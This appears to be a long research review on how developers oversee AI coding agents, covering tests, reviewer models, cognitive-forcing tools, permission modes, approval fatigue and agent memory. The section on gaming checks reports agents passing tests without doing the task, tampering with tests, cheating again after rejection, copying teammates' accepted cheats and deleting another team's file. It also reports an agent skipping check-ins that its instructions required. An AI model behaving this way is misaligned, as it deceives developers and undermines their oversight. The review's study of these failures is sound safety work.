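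Suppose an agent misunderstands 20 of Ana's 100 requests, and the code for the other 80 is correct and passes its tests. If independent tests catch 16 of the misunderstandings, 84 changes pass and 4 of them (5%) are wrong. If the agent writes the tests, they may contain the same misunderstandings and catch only 4. Then 96 changes pass and 16 of them (17%) are wrong, but the passing tests look the same to Ana as in the first case.

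TiCoder's tests also come from the model that writes the code, but the developer decides whether each expected result is right. Ana could check an agent's tests in a similar way by reading the expected results instead of only checking that the tests pass. This may work better for single examples than for general rules like the assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, where programmers missed about half of the incorrect ones. On one TiCoder task, both proposed tests had wrong expected results, and everyone asked to approve or reject them rejected both, but this was only a handful of people working on an easy problem.

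### When an agent games the check

An agent can also pass a good test without doing the task. If Ana's test uses two meetings that touch at 10:00, the agent might add a special case for 10:00 and leave the function wrong for every other time. This is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

Some models cheat far more than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and, at the other extreme, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

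These rates probably don't apply directly to Ana's work, because Gray Swan's definition covers more than gaming tests. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another team was still using. If the rates did apply, Ana could expect about one cheat in 100 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 63 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even if only the rough order of the models carries over, she can't safely transfer her habits from one to another. If she has learned that passing tests usually mean a finished job, she needs to check whether that holds for each new model. The company's name is a poor guide, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

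The cheating rate also depends on what agents see their teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models. Agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A model that behaves well alone may therefore need closer checking when it can see its teammates' work.

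Developers report that AI agents cheat in ordinary use, including by tampering with tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection doesn't count the runs that went well, so it can't show how common cheating is.

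Ana can make it harder for the agent to cheat by keeping some tests where it can't read or change them. One developer who used Vibe-GUIDE wanted to do this.

### Asking a second model to review

A separate model can read every changed line and the full log of the agent's actions much faster than Ana could. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, and NIST, the US standards agency, have used models to search agents' logs for cheating. NIST's researchers checked by hand each successful cheat they reported, and both organisations warn that their tools may have missed others. If a reviewing model reports a specific problem, Ana can check it herself, but she learns less if the model finds nothing.

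Agents may cheat again after being caught. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents did so after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, so the reviewer would have to examine every later change too.

A more basic objection is that the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. A reviewer that finds 70% of the 20 misunderstandings in Ana's 100 requests would catch 14. But if 12 of the 20 come from gaps in her requests, and the reviewer fills those gaps the same way the agent did, it can catch only 70% of the other eight, or about six.

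A team could estimate the overlap by giving both models changes with known faults and comparing which faults each one misses. A reviewer model from a different company might share fewer of the agent's coding errors, but its judgment on whether back-to-back meetings clash would still be a guess if nobody had written down the answer. With the examples Ana has already approved, it could check the code against her decision.

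## When is it worth interrupting a developer to make them think?

Tests and maps make code easier to check, but developers can still skip the checking, as they sometimes did with Vibe-GUIDE's map. A tool can instead add metacognitive friction, a deliberate pause or question that lets work continue only after the developer has thought about the code. This takes time even when there is no mistake to find.

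### Cognitive forcing

The idea comes largely from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to reconsider a diagnosis before acting on it. These are cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to click to request it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

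| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse than those without AI on the meals it misidentified. The 19-point gain on those meals, which were a quarter of the total, should have raised the overall score by about 5 points, but it rose by only 1. Participants probably lost most of the benefit by ignoring some good advice or never asking for it.

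The evidence that forcing designs reduce satisfaction is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower with forcing, but both differences could be due to chance. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex. The main evidence for a trade-off is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but this correlation could simply mean that trusting people accept more bad advice.

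Forcing people to think may also help some more than others. On meals where the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found most people would rather avoid the effort. If developers can switch forcing off, those who need it most may be the first to do so.

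Choosing an ingredient is also very different from programming, where developers would have to write the function by hand to make their own choice first. A less demanding version could ask Ana whether two meetings should conflict if one starts just as the other ends, and only then show her the code.

### The Explanation Gate

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a much stricter form of friction with 78 novice programmers. ("Epistemic debt" here means much the same as cognitive debt.) The participants were students or recent graduates of coding bootcamps who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web interfaces.

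In autumn 2025, 26 of them worked by hand, 26 used an AI editor freely, and 26 used the same editor with an Explanation Gate. Both AI groups had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gate worked like this:

1. If two or more lines, or at least 50 characters, appeared in the code at once, the tool treated them as AI-written and blocked the change.
2. It asked the participant to explain the code's "causal logic" and how it handled state updates, meaning changes to the data the program keeps track of.
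3. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5. Sankaranarayanan chose a model from another company because models tend to prefer their own style.
4. A score of 3 or more unlocked the change. Below that, GPT-4o asked two or three guiding questions and the participant tried again.

The table shows the rubric with invented answers about Ana's clash check.

| Score | What the explanation does | Example |
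|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the code or says something irrelevant | "It checks whether two bookings clash." |
| 2 | Identifies one relevant feature | "It compares start and end times." |
| 3 (pass) | Explains how the parts work together and why | "Each booking has to start before the other ends, so meetings that only touch don't clash." |
| 4 | Begins to consider unusual cases or limits | "Also, I'm not sure it works if the bookings use different time zones." |
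| 5 | Covers unusual cases and wider consequences | "Two people could still book at the same instant, so the database needs its own rule." |

Participants had up to 90 minutes to build an application for choosing university courses. Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and added a bug to each program. With the bug, courses appeared to save but could vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

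| Result | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 12 automated tests | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Repaired the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| Failed to repair it | 31% | 77% | 38% |

The two AI groups built about equally good programs, but twice as many people failed the repair in the unrestricted group as in the gated group. The gated group did nearly as well at repair as the group that had worked by hand. The gated group took 16 minutes (about a third) longer to build the program than the unrestricted group, but was still faster than the manual group. Each group had only 26 people, so the true difference in repair rates between the AI groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points.

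The paper also calculates each group's "debt" by subtracting its repair rate from its test score, which gives 69 points without the gate and 28 with it. The repair rates alone are easier to interpret, because the debt subtracts a share of people from a share of tests.

### Was it the explaining?

Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so the gate very probably caused most of the gap. But explaining the code was only one of several things the gate involved.

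Practice is the most serious alternative explanation. The gate always asked about state updates, and the bug broke a state update. In the paper's example of an answer that deserves a 3, a student explains that the keyword "await" makes the application wait for the database before updating the list of courses, and the bug removed that keyword. Participants with the gate may have rehearsed the answer to the later test, sometimes more than once. Of those who repaired the bug, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look, which is equally consistent with rehearsal and a general gain in understanding. A bug in the code that detects overlapping courses would have been a fairer test.

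Extra time may also explain some of the gap, as Sankaranarayanan concedes. The gated group spent 16 more minutes building, and no group was given the extra time without also having to explain anything. Extra time probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since people who typed out AI code in Shen and Tamkin's experiment scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

People also learned from the gate, which took them 2.4 attempts on average to pass. Between attempts, they received guiding questions from GPT-4o. A tool might provide much of the benefit by showing such questions without blocking anything.

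In the study's unrestricted group, the six people who repaired the bug had asked the AI for an average of 4.2 explanations, compared with 0.4 among the rest. But they chose to ask, and may have been better programmers from the start. The comparison with the manual group is also uneven, because that group's programs were less complete, so its members may have had less code to search.

Two more groups would distinguish most of these explanations. One would wait as long as the gated group but explain nothing, and the other would get the guiding questions with no lock. Each participant should then try to fix two bugs, only one of them related to the gate's questions.

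### Would the gate help professionals?

Explaining routine React code mostly wastes the time of a developer who already knows React, as Sankaranarayanan acknowledges. Such a developer might notice the missing keyword without having explained the code. But professionals often work with tools they don't know, like the developer in an earlier study who shipped a feature in Go a month after he started using it. A gate might help them in those cases, as it helped the novices.

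Participants also couldn't use AI for the repair task, unlike in most professional work. Ana would normally ask an AI to find the bug. Understanding the program might still help her describe the problem and reject a bad fix, but the experiment didn't measure either.

A gate like this would be hard to use with a coding agent. Participants met it 6.6 times on average and spent about 14 minutes on it in total, or roughly two minutes each time. At that rate, if an agent made 40 separate edits of more than two lines, Ana would need about 80 minutes to explain them all. She could explain the whole change once before merging, but that is a different design, and one explanation of six files could easily miss the line that matters.

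The gate also checks only whether Ana's explanation matches the code, not whether the code does what she wants. If the function wrongly treats touching meetings as a clash, she can pass by correctly explaining that it does. She may notice the mistake while writing the explanation, but the gate doesn't require her to. Asking her what result she expects, as TiCoder does, would catch this mistake more directly.

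### Reflecting before a hint

Some tools for students take a gentler approach. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials in an online data science course at the University of Michigan in 2024. Students who were stuck could request an AI-generated debugging hint, and the system asked some of them to write a short reflection, which they could leave blank.

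The first trial had 34 students. Some reflected before seeing the hint, some afterwards, and some not at all. Students left fewer reflections blank when the question came before the hint. Of the 18 reflections written after the hint, 11 mostly judged the hint, with comments such as "hint was not relevant". Students rated 54% of hints helpful if they had to reflect first and 61% if they didn't reflect, a difference that could easily be chance.

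In the second trial, all 64 students who received at least one hint saw the question first. An open version asked what the bug might be, and a directed version also asked how the bug affected the program and how to fix it. Students who saw the directed version suggested a fix more often, but they rated fewer hints helpful (p = 0.017). They were no more likely to solve the problem on their next attempt.

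Choi and colleagues see a trade-off between good reflection and satisfaction. The second trial offers some evidence for this, but they counted a suggested fix as a sign of better reflection, and only the directed version asked for a fix. They also treated each rating as independent, although many came from the same student, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The system also used students' reflections to write the hints, so a student who had just suggested the right fix might find a hint less helpful because it told her nothing new.

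In *Plan More, Debug Less*, Phung, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of help students choose. Their 102 students could request up to five hints per question, choosing among planning hints about the steps to take, debugging hints about a fault, and optimization hints about making working code faster or clearer. The class was probably the same one as in the second reflection trial, since both papers report 102 students and 411 debugging hints.

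Students also requested 258 planning hints and 56 optimization hints. They rated planning hints more highly than debugging hints and returned to them more often. The median time before their next request or submission was 14 minutes after a planning hint and 7 minutes after a debugging hint. Some of that difference is expected, because a student who has just received a plan still has to write the code.

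Students who requested planning hints solved more questions than those who requested none. Phung and colleagues point out that the hints may not be the cause, because students who plan well may both request planning hints and get better results. Stronger students did request more planning hints. On harder questions, students asked for more debugging help but no more planning help, even though planning may matter most there. The students Ma and colleagues studied in Japan showed a similar preference.

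Students who choose their own help can also choose the wrong kind. Some asked for optimization hints when they needed debugging hints, and on easier questions, students who requested optimization hints did worse than those who requested none. A student who doesn't know what is wrong can't reliably choose the right help, so a short question such as "Do you know what steps you need?" might help her more than a menu of hints.

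### Choosing the moment

Friction interrupts developers to make them think. Proactive assistants interrupt them to offer help before they ask. Both have to find a good moment.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students write three small Python programs with different versions of a GPT-4 assistant. One version mostly answered requests. Another also stepped in by itself, for example when the student ran the program, pasted several lines or did nothing for 30 seconds. The third stepped in at the same moments and showed a cursor and short status messages so the student could see what the AI was doing.

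| Average result | On request | Proactive | Proactive and visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent interpreting each AI action | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Felt disruption (1–7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Students took about 17 minutes per program, with no significant difference between versions, even though they spent less time on each AI message when the assistant was proactive. Some of the messages were trivial, such as acknowledging that a piece of code was finished. The visible version seemed a little less disruptive than the other proactive one, but that difference could be due to chance.

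Students' engagement depended on when the intervention came. They engaged with 73% of interventions that followed a multi-line paste and 67% of those that followed running the program, but ignored about half of those that came when they finished a block of code. Idleness was a poor signal for when to interrupt, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Debugging made up 26% of all interactions but only 7% of disruptions, probably because a student who has just seen an error message is already looking for help.

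Professionals also seem to prefer help at a natural break. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied 15 developers who used a proactive assistant for five days of normal work in 2025. The assistant offered to suggest improvements to their code at three moments.

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
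| After a commit (saving a finished set of changes to the project's history) | 155 | 52% | not reported |
| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Timing may not be the whole explanation, because the assistant also offered different things at different moments. It reviewed finished work after a commit, but after a rejected edit it offered more of what the developer had just turned down, which one participant compared to an advertisement.

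Developers took 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant had started the conversation, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant's help was better timed, but the suggestions could also have been simpler, or developers could have checked them less carefully. The faster decisions weren't necessarily better, since only 27% of participants rated the suggestions reliable.

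Proactive help can make people more productive and still annoy them. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which people completed 12–18% more programming tasks with a proactive chat assistant than with an ordinary one. When the assistant made suggestions more often, people still got more done, but only half as many preferred it to the ordinary version. A company that judged assistants only by completed tasks might therefore choose one that many developers would switch off.

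### When to show a completion

Code completion has the same timing problem many times an hour. One student in Pu and colleagues' study turned Copilot off to concentrate and on again for ideas. A tool could make that decision for each suggestion. As a simple illustration, let a be the chance that Ana accepts a suggestion, s the time it saves if she does, and r the time she needs to read it and return to her own thought. Showing the suggestion saves her time on average when a × s > r.

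Suppose an accepted suggestion saves 10 seconds. While Ana types a list of similar form fields, she has a 60% chance of accepting a suggestion and needs 2 seconds to read it, so showing it saves her 4 seconds on average. While she works out the rule for touching meetings, she has a 20% chance of accepting a suggestion and needs 15 seconds to recover her train of thought, so showing it slows her down by 13 seconds on average.

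This rule is seriously flawed because it counts every accepted suggestion as a success, including the wrong ones. A tool that learned only from acceptances could become very good at showing plausible mistakes. The rule also ignores that waiting may let Ana reach her own answer first, which she can then compare with the suggestion.

### Habituation and gaming

The main argument for interrupting developers is that it improves their understanding, and the best evidence for this here is the Explanation Gate. The main objections are that interruptions take time and that developers stop noticing them or find ways around them.

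People can get used to almost any prompt. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many approval requests. The Explanation Gate is harder to dismiss by reflex because it requires a written answer. But participants saw it only a few times in one session, so we can't tell how they would respond after seeing it many times. Developers in Kuo and colleagues' study kept opening the assistant's offers at a similar rate over the five days, but the number of active users fell from 18 to 8, and those who had tired of the offers may have left.

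Users often tried to game the gate from the start. Of the explanations it rejected, 62% just repeated the request or the names in the code, though some of these users may have been trying honestly. Users could instead ask another AI for the explanation, which would probably pass and teach them very little. Because the gate always asks the same question, they could also learn a formula, such as "it waits for the data before updating the screen, which keeps them in step".

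Varying the question would make stock answers less useful, and asking for a prediction might work better still. For example, the tool could ask, "What will this return for two meetings that touch at 10:00?" Ana can answer in a few seconds, and the tool can check her answer by running the code. She could still ask an AI, but that would save her less effort.

### Learning and routine work

Whether friction is worthwhile depends a lot on what the developer is trying to achieve. The gate added 16 minutes and cut the chance of a failed repair by 38 percentage points. If Ana were certain to face such a repair without AI, the gate would save her time on average whenever a failure lost her more than about 42 minutes (16 / 0.38). If the chance of facing it were only 5%, a failure would have to lose her more than about 14 hours. She also knows more than the novices did, so the gate would probably help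 her less, which would raise these thresholds.

For a student, this calculation leaves out the main benefit, which is learning. She may never use the course application again, but what she learns about React may help with every program she writes afterwards. She may also get better at noticing what she doesn't understand, since Tankelevitch and colleagues cite evidence that people can learn metacognitive skills. Slower work and lower satisfaction are reasonable trade-offs if she does learn more. In the study of the gate, the repair task came immediately after the building task, so the results can't show how much of the benefit lasts.

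In routine work, friction makes more sense for a few decisions than for all generated code. Before an agent builds the profile page, it could ask Ana who is allowed to edit a profile. Answering would take her ten seconds and might prevent the missing permission check. Making her explain how the page displays a phone number would take longer and prevent very little. If a question can wait, the studies of proactive help suggest asking it just after she runs or commits the code, but a question about what to build has to come earlier.

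A developer can be learning in the morning and doing routine work in the afternoon, so a fixed "beginner" or "expert" setting would often be wrong. Sankaranarayanan proposes a gate that requires less as the learner improves. Such a tool needs a way to distinguish improvement from rehearsed answers, for example by occasionally asking the learner to predict what a new piece of code will do.

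## Which designs help developers direct agents and keep track of them?

A well-timed question can make Ana think about code she has just received, but when she works with an agent, she also has to direct work that hasn't happened yet and catch up on work she didn't watch. This involves agreeing on a plan, granting permissions, choosing when the agent should consult her, finding out what it remembers about her project, and resuming work after a break. Researchers and companies have built designs for each of these tasks, but companies have documented many more features than anyone has tested.

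### Agreeing on a plan

Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes Claude Code's plan mode. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but in most sessions it can't edit the source code until the developer approves. The developer can rewrite the plan in a text editor, ask for more planning, or accept it.

Accepting a plan also settles how closely Ana will supervise the work. She can review each edit herself or leave that to an automated check, and the automated option is usually listed first. With one keystroke, she may agree that the plan for preventing double bookings is right and stop the agent from asking her about the commands it will use. These are separate judgements, because a sensible plan can involve a risky command.

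Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests, which may mean they read plans more closely. Ana can correct "treat touching meetings as a clash" in a plan before any code exists. But there is little evidence that approving plans leads to better code. The closest test is Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study of editable assumptions, in which people felt more in control but didn't clearly do better.

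An agent may also stray from a plan after Ana approves it. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted agents to check in when they strayed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

### Granting permission

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent needs the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. This can lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

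An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose an agent sends Ana 100 requests a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and she needs 15 seconds to read each one properly. She would spend 25 minutes a day reading and find one harmful request every ten days, after more than four hours of work. She would also learn from almost every click that clicking is safe. If a filter showed her only five requests a day, including nine in ten of the harmful ones, about one in 56 would be harmful. She would find one for every 14 minutes of reading, but would never see the harmful requests the filter missed.

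For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read the agent's requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

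About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges. They may not do so in practice, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Approval requests can also be too vague to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information (some involved both). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common requests show only a raw command on one line, while requests to edit files often include a preview of the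 changes.

An agent can ask for approval less often if it runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can act freely because it can't reach anything outside. OpenAI's documentation for its agent, Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it has to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests for approval by 84%. However, a sandbox protects Ana only if somebody has set its limits correctly.

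A second model can also answer the requests. In Codex, a separate agent can review requests to leave the sandbox, although OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer in May 2026. OpenAI argues that an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, so a different agent should enforce it. Claude Code's default automated check, auto mode, does the same job. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

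OpenAI says its reviewer makes Codex stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and approves about 99% of what it reviews. These figures show fewer interruptions, but they don't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer catches. Anthropic did measure this for its auto mode, using planted commands. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers caught only six of those 116. Adding human review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, though a developer protecting her own database might catch more than the testers did.

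Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode, though, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### Choosing when to be consulted

According to its documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. These questions differ from permission requests because a second model can judge whether a command is dangerous but can't supply what Ana left out of her request. In the survey of 203 developers, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

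In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 coding-agent users, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Shukla and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 81% of 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way rather than only at the end. Both results are about preferences, and people may prefer check-ins that don't help them catch mistakes.

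Hedwig is a research agent that learns when to consult the developer. The developer can set firm rules, such as never writing to the live system's configuration files, and a program outside the model enforces them. Softer preferences, such as reusing existing code where possible, go to the model as text. For everything else, Hedwig calculates a score from 13 features of each proposed action, including its size, how much of the project it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions.

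- Above 0.90, the action goes ahead and appears only in a summary at the end.
- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead, but Hedwig marks it for the developer to inspect later.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks.

If Ana refuses three changes to the file that defines how other programs make bookings, Hedwig will ask about that file more readily. If she approves five changes to a file of small helper functions, it will ask about that file less. She can inspect what it has learned and withdraw her trust from one topic without resetting the rest.

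Nobody has tested Hedwig in a formal user study. Shukla and colleagues trained it on the invented decisions of a cautious developer and a permissive one, then gave it two small tasks involving 11 file changes. They compared it with Claude Code, which had each developer's preferences in an instruction file. Another AI model decided which changes called for a check-in.

| Simulated developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code with written preferences |
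|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Code skipped two check-ins that its instructions explicitly required, which suggests that a written preference is less reliable than a rule the software enforces. But Hedwig checked in too often in both cases, and the researchers ran each condition only once. The result shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't establish that it helps developers.

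Hedwig may also mistake fatigue for trust when it learns from approvals. If Ana clicks "approve" because she is tired, it may show her even less. It treats a past approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so most of them might meet that threshold. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help it tell trust from fatigue, but Shukla and colleagues haven't tested this. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

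### Seeing what the agent remembers

Coding agents increasingly carry information from one session or project to the next. They may save a developer's preferences automatically or read them from a file that both the developer and the agent can edit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemoSync* that this splits Nelson and Narens's loop of monitoring and control between a person and a machine. The developer judges what the agent should remember, where it applies and when it is out of date, while the agent stores the information, retrieves it and applies it to the code. The developer now has to monitor and control through an interface, and if they can't see what the agent has stored, they may not know there is anything to correct.

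The comparison is useful but inexact. Nelson and Narens studied how well people judge their own memories, while Ana is checking something closer to a colleague's notes. She can judge her own knowledge accurately without knowing what is in the notes.

Zhang and colleagues first interviewed 12 developers who used agents on several projects, and went through their conversation logs and memory files with them. Eleven rarely looked at individual memories, and one found that his agent had saved more than a thousand lines. Ten usually copied instructions into new projects with little revision, which often made the agent behave unexpectedly. Eleven couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. All 12 wanted to see and edit the memories their agents were using.

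The researchers then built MemoSync, which gives each memory a scope: personal (all of a developer's work), one project, or one session. Suppose it proposes saving Ana's rule that touching meetings don't clash, and she carelessly accepts a personal scope. A month later, she starts a system for lending laboratory equipment that needs 15 minutes' cleaning between loans, and the rule leaks into it. She has several chances to notice:

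1. Before each run, MemoSync lists the memories the agent will use and how it expects to use them. Beside this rule it might say "let a loan start when the previous one ends". Ana can remove the rule from the list.
2. During the run, the agent cites memories in its replies. She can point to a citation to see the rule and its scope, stop the agent, and write a correction it must follow.
3. Afterwards, an audit reports whether each memory shaped the work, was violated, didn't apply or had no visible effect.
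4. In the memory library, she can move the rule to the booking project, where it belongs.

The audit would show that the rule shaped the work, because the agent obeyed it. This kind of audit helps Ana catch an agent that ignores a memory, but she has to notice for herself when a memory doesn't belong.

When a developer wants to reuse a rule from an old project, MemoSync shows her the original, a general version without that project's details, and a version rewritten for the new project, so that she can check each before accepting it.

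Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people who had used AI coding tools. Over about two hours, each person extended an apartment-rental website and a car-rental website, with two sessions on each. All used the same coding agent and model, but a third had MemoSync, a third had memory that the agent managed automatically, and a third shared an editable text file with the agent.

| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
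|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Stored content matched what the person wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Person judged the stored content accurately | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Monitoring actions, such as opening a memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Control actions, such as editing or approving one | 25.3 | under 1 | under 1 |

MemoSync was significantly better than both alternatives on every row, counting more monitoring and control as better. But the main measure of alignment combined content with scope. Participants rated each memory's content from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then gave any memory with the wrong scope a 0. On this measure, MemoSync averaged 69.0%, significantly more than the shared file's 50.0% (p = 0.005). Its lead over automatic memory could be due to chance, both on this measure (p = 0.101) and on scope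 alone (p = 0.126).

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that MemoSync prevents leaks like Ana's. The researchers also chose two similar projects so that memories from one would be useful in the other, which meant a leaked rule would rarely have done harm.

The alignment scores have other weaknesses. Participants rated only memories that the agent had stored, so the scores don't reflect anything it failed to save. MemoSync's users had approved many of these memories themselves, which may have made their ratings more generous. Because every memory on the questionnaire was in storage, the accurate answer about its content was always 5. A participant who simply trusted the agent and answered 5 throughout would have received a perfect monitoring score.

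An AI model graded the finished websites against a fixed list, so the task scores don't depend on participants' opinions. MemoSync's advantage appeared in the first session, before there was anything to carry over from another project. Reviewing memories before each run may have helped people give better instructions from the start. People with automatic memory had higher alignment than those with the shared file but lower task scores, so better alignment didn't always go with better code.

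Zhang and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis to see how MemoSync improved alignment. More accurate monitoring appeared to account for 11 percentage points of its advantage over automatic memory and 20 points of its advantage over the shared file. The 11-point estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 21.5. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and like Fan and colleagues' analysis of fatigue, it can't prove cause and effect. The monitoring and alignment scores also came from the same questionnaire, so anyone who tended to give high ratings would have scored well on both.

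MemoSync's users performed about 96 monitoring and control actions over the four sessions, compared with fewer than ten in each of the other two groups, yet they didn't report a higher workload. Further tests showed that a medium or larger difference in workload was unlikely, but they didn't rule out a small one. Perhaps each action took less effort because the tool brought memories to people instead of making them search. But the students in White and colleagues' study also reported no extra workload from AI, even though they reacted more slowly, so workload ratings may miss some of the effort.

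### Picking up the work again

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One gave the agent a task, went to write a paper, and came back to find that the audit had flagged an instruction the agent hadn't followed. He said he would have missed it previously. Another called the running record of memory use "an anchor between me and the agent", because it replaced some of the notes he used to keep by hand.

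Six of the nine participants gave the agent a larger share of the activity as the week went on. Some said they had become more willing to delegate, which could reflect well-founded trust or growing complacency. The study had no comparison group, and participants could use the AI models for free. Several also wanted fewer confirmations, especially for simple instructions, so MemoSync could itself cause approval fatigue over a longer period.

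Ana can use a record of memory use to see which instructions guided the agent, and a map like Vibe-GUIDE's to see which parts of the project it changed. She needs both after a long break, but few developers seem to keep any such record. Only 20% of the 203 developers surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

If Ana finds that the agent went wrong while she was away, she also needs a checkpoint, a saved state she can return to. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relied on backups and Git, a system that stores earlier versions of code. Claude Code's automatic reviewer checks for unsaved work in Git before allowing a command that could discard that work. But restoring the code won't bring back bookings the agent deleted from the live database, so a checkpoint doesn't make every action reversible. None of these studies measured whether checkpoints help developers recover sooner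 or encourage them to check less.

### How much should the agent show?

MemoSync's experiment provides some evidence against simply showing everything. The group with the shared file could read all of it at any time but judged its contents least accurately. A short list of the memories that matter now is easier to check than a long file.

The agent chooses what goes on the list. If it leaves out the rule about cleaning time, Ana may approve an incomplete list because everything on it is right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools also show what the agent left out and why. A brief summary that links to the full record would probably work better than either alone, if developers sometimes open the record.

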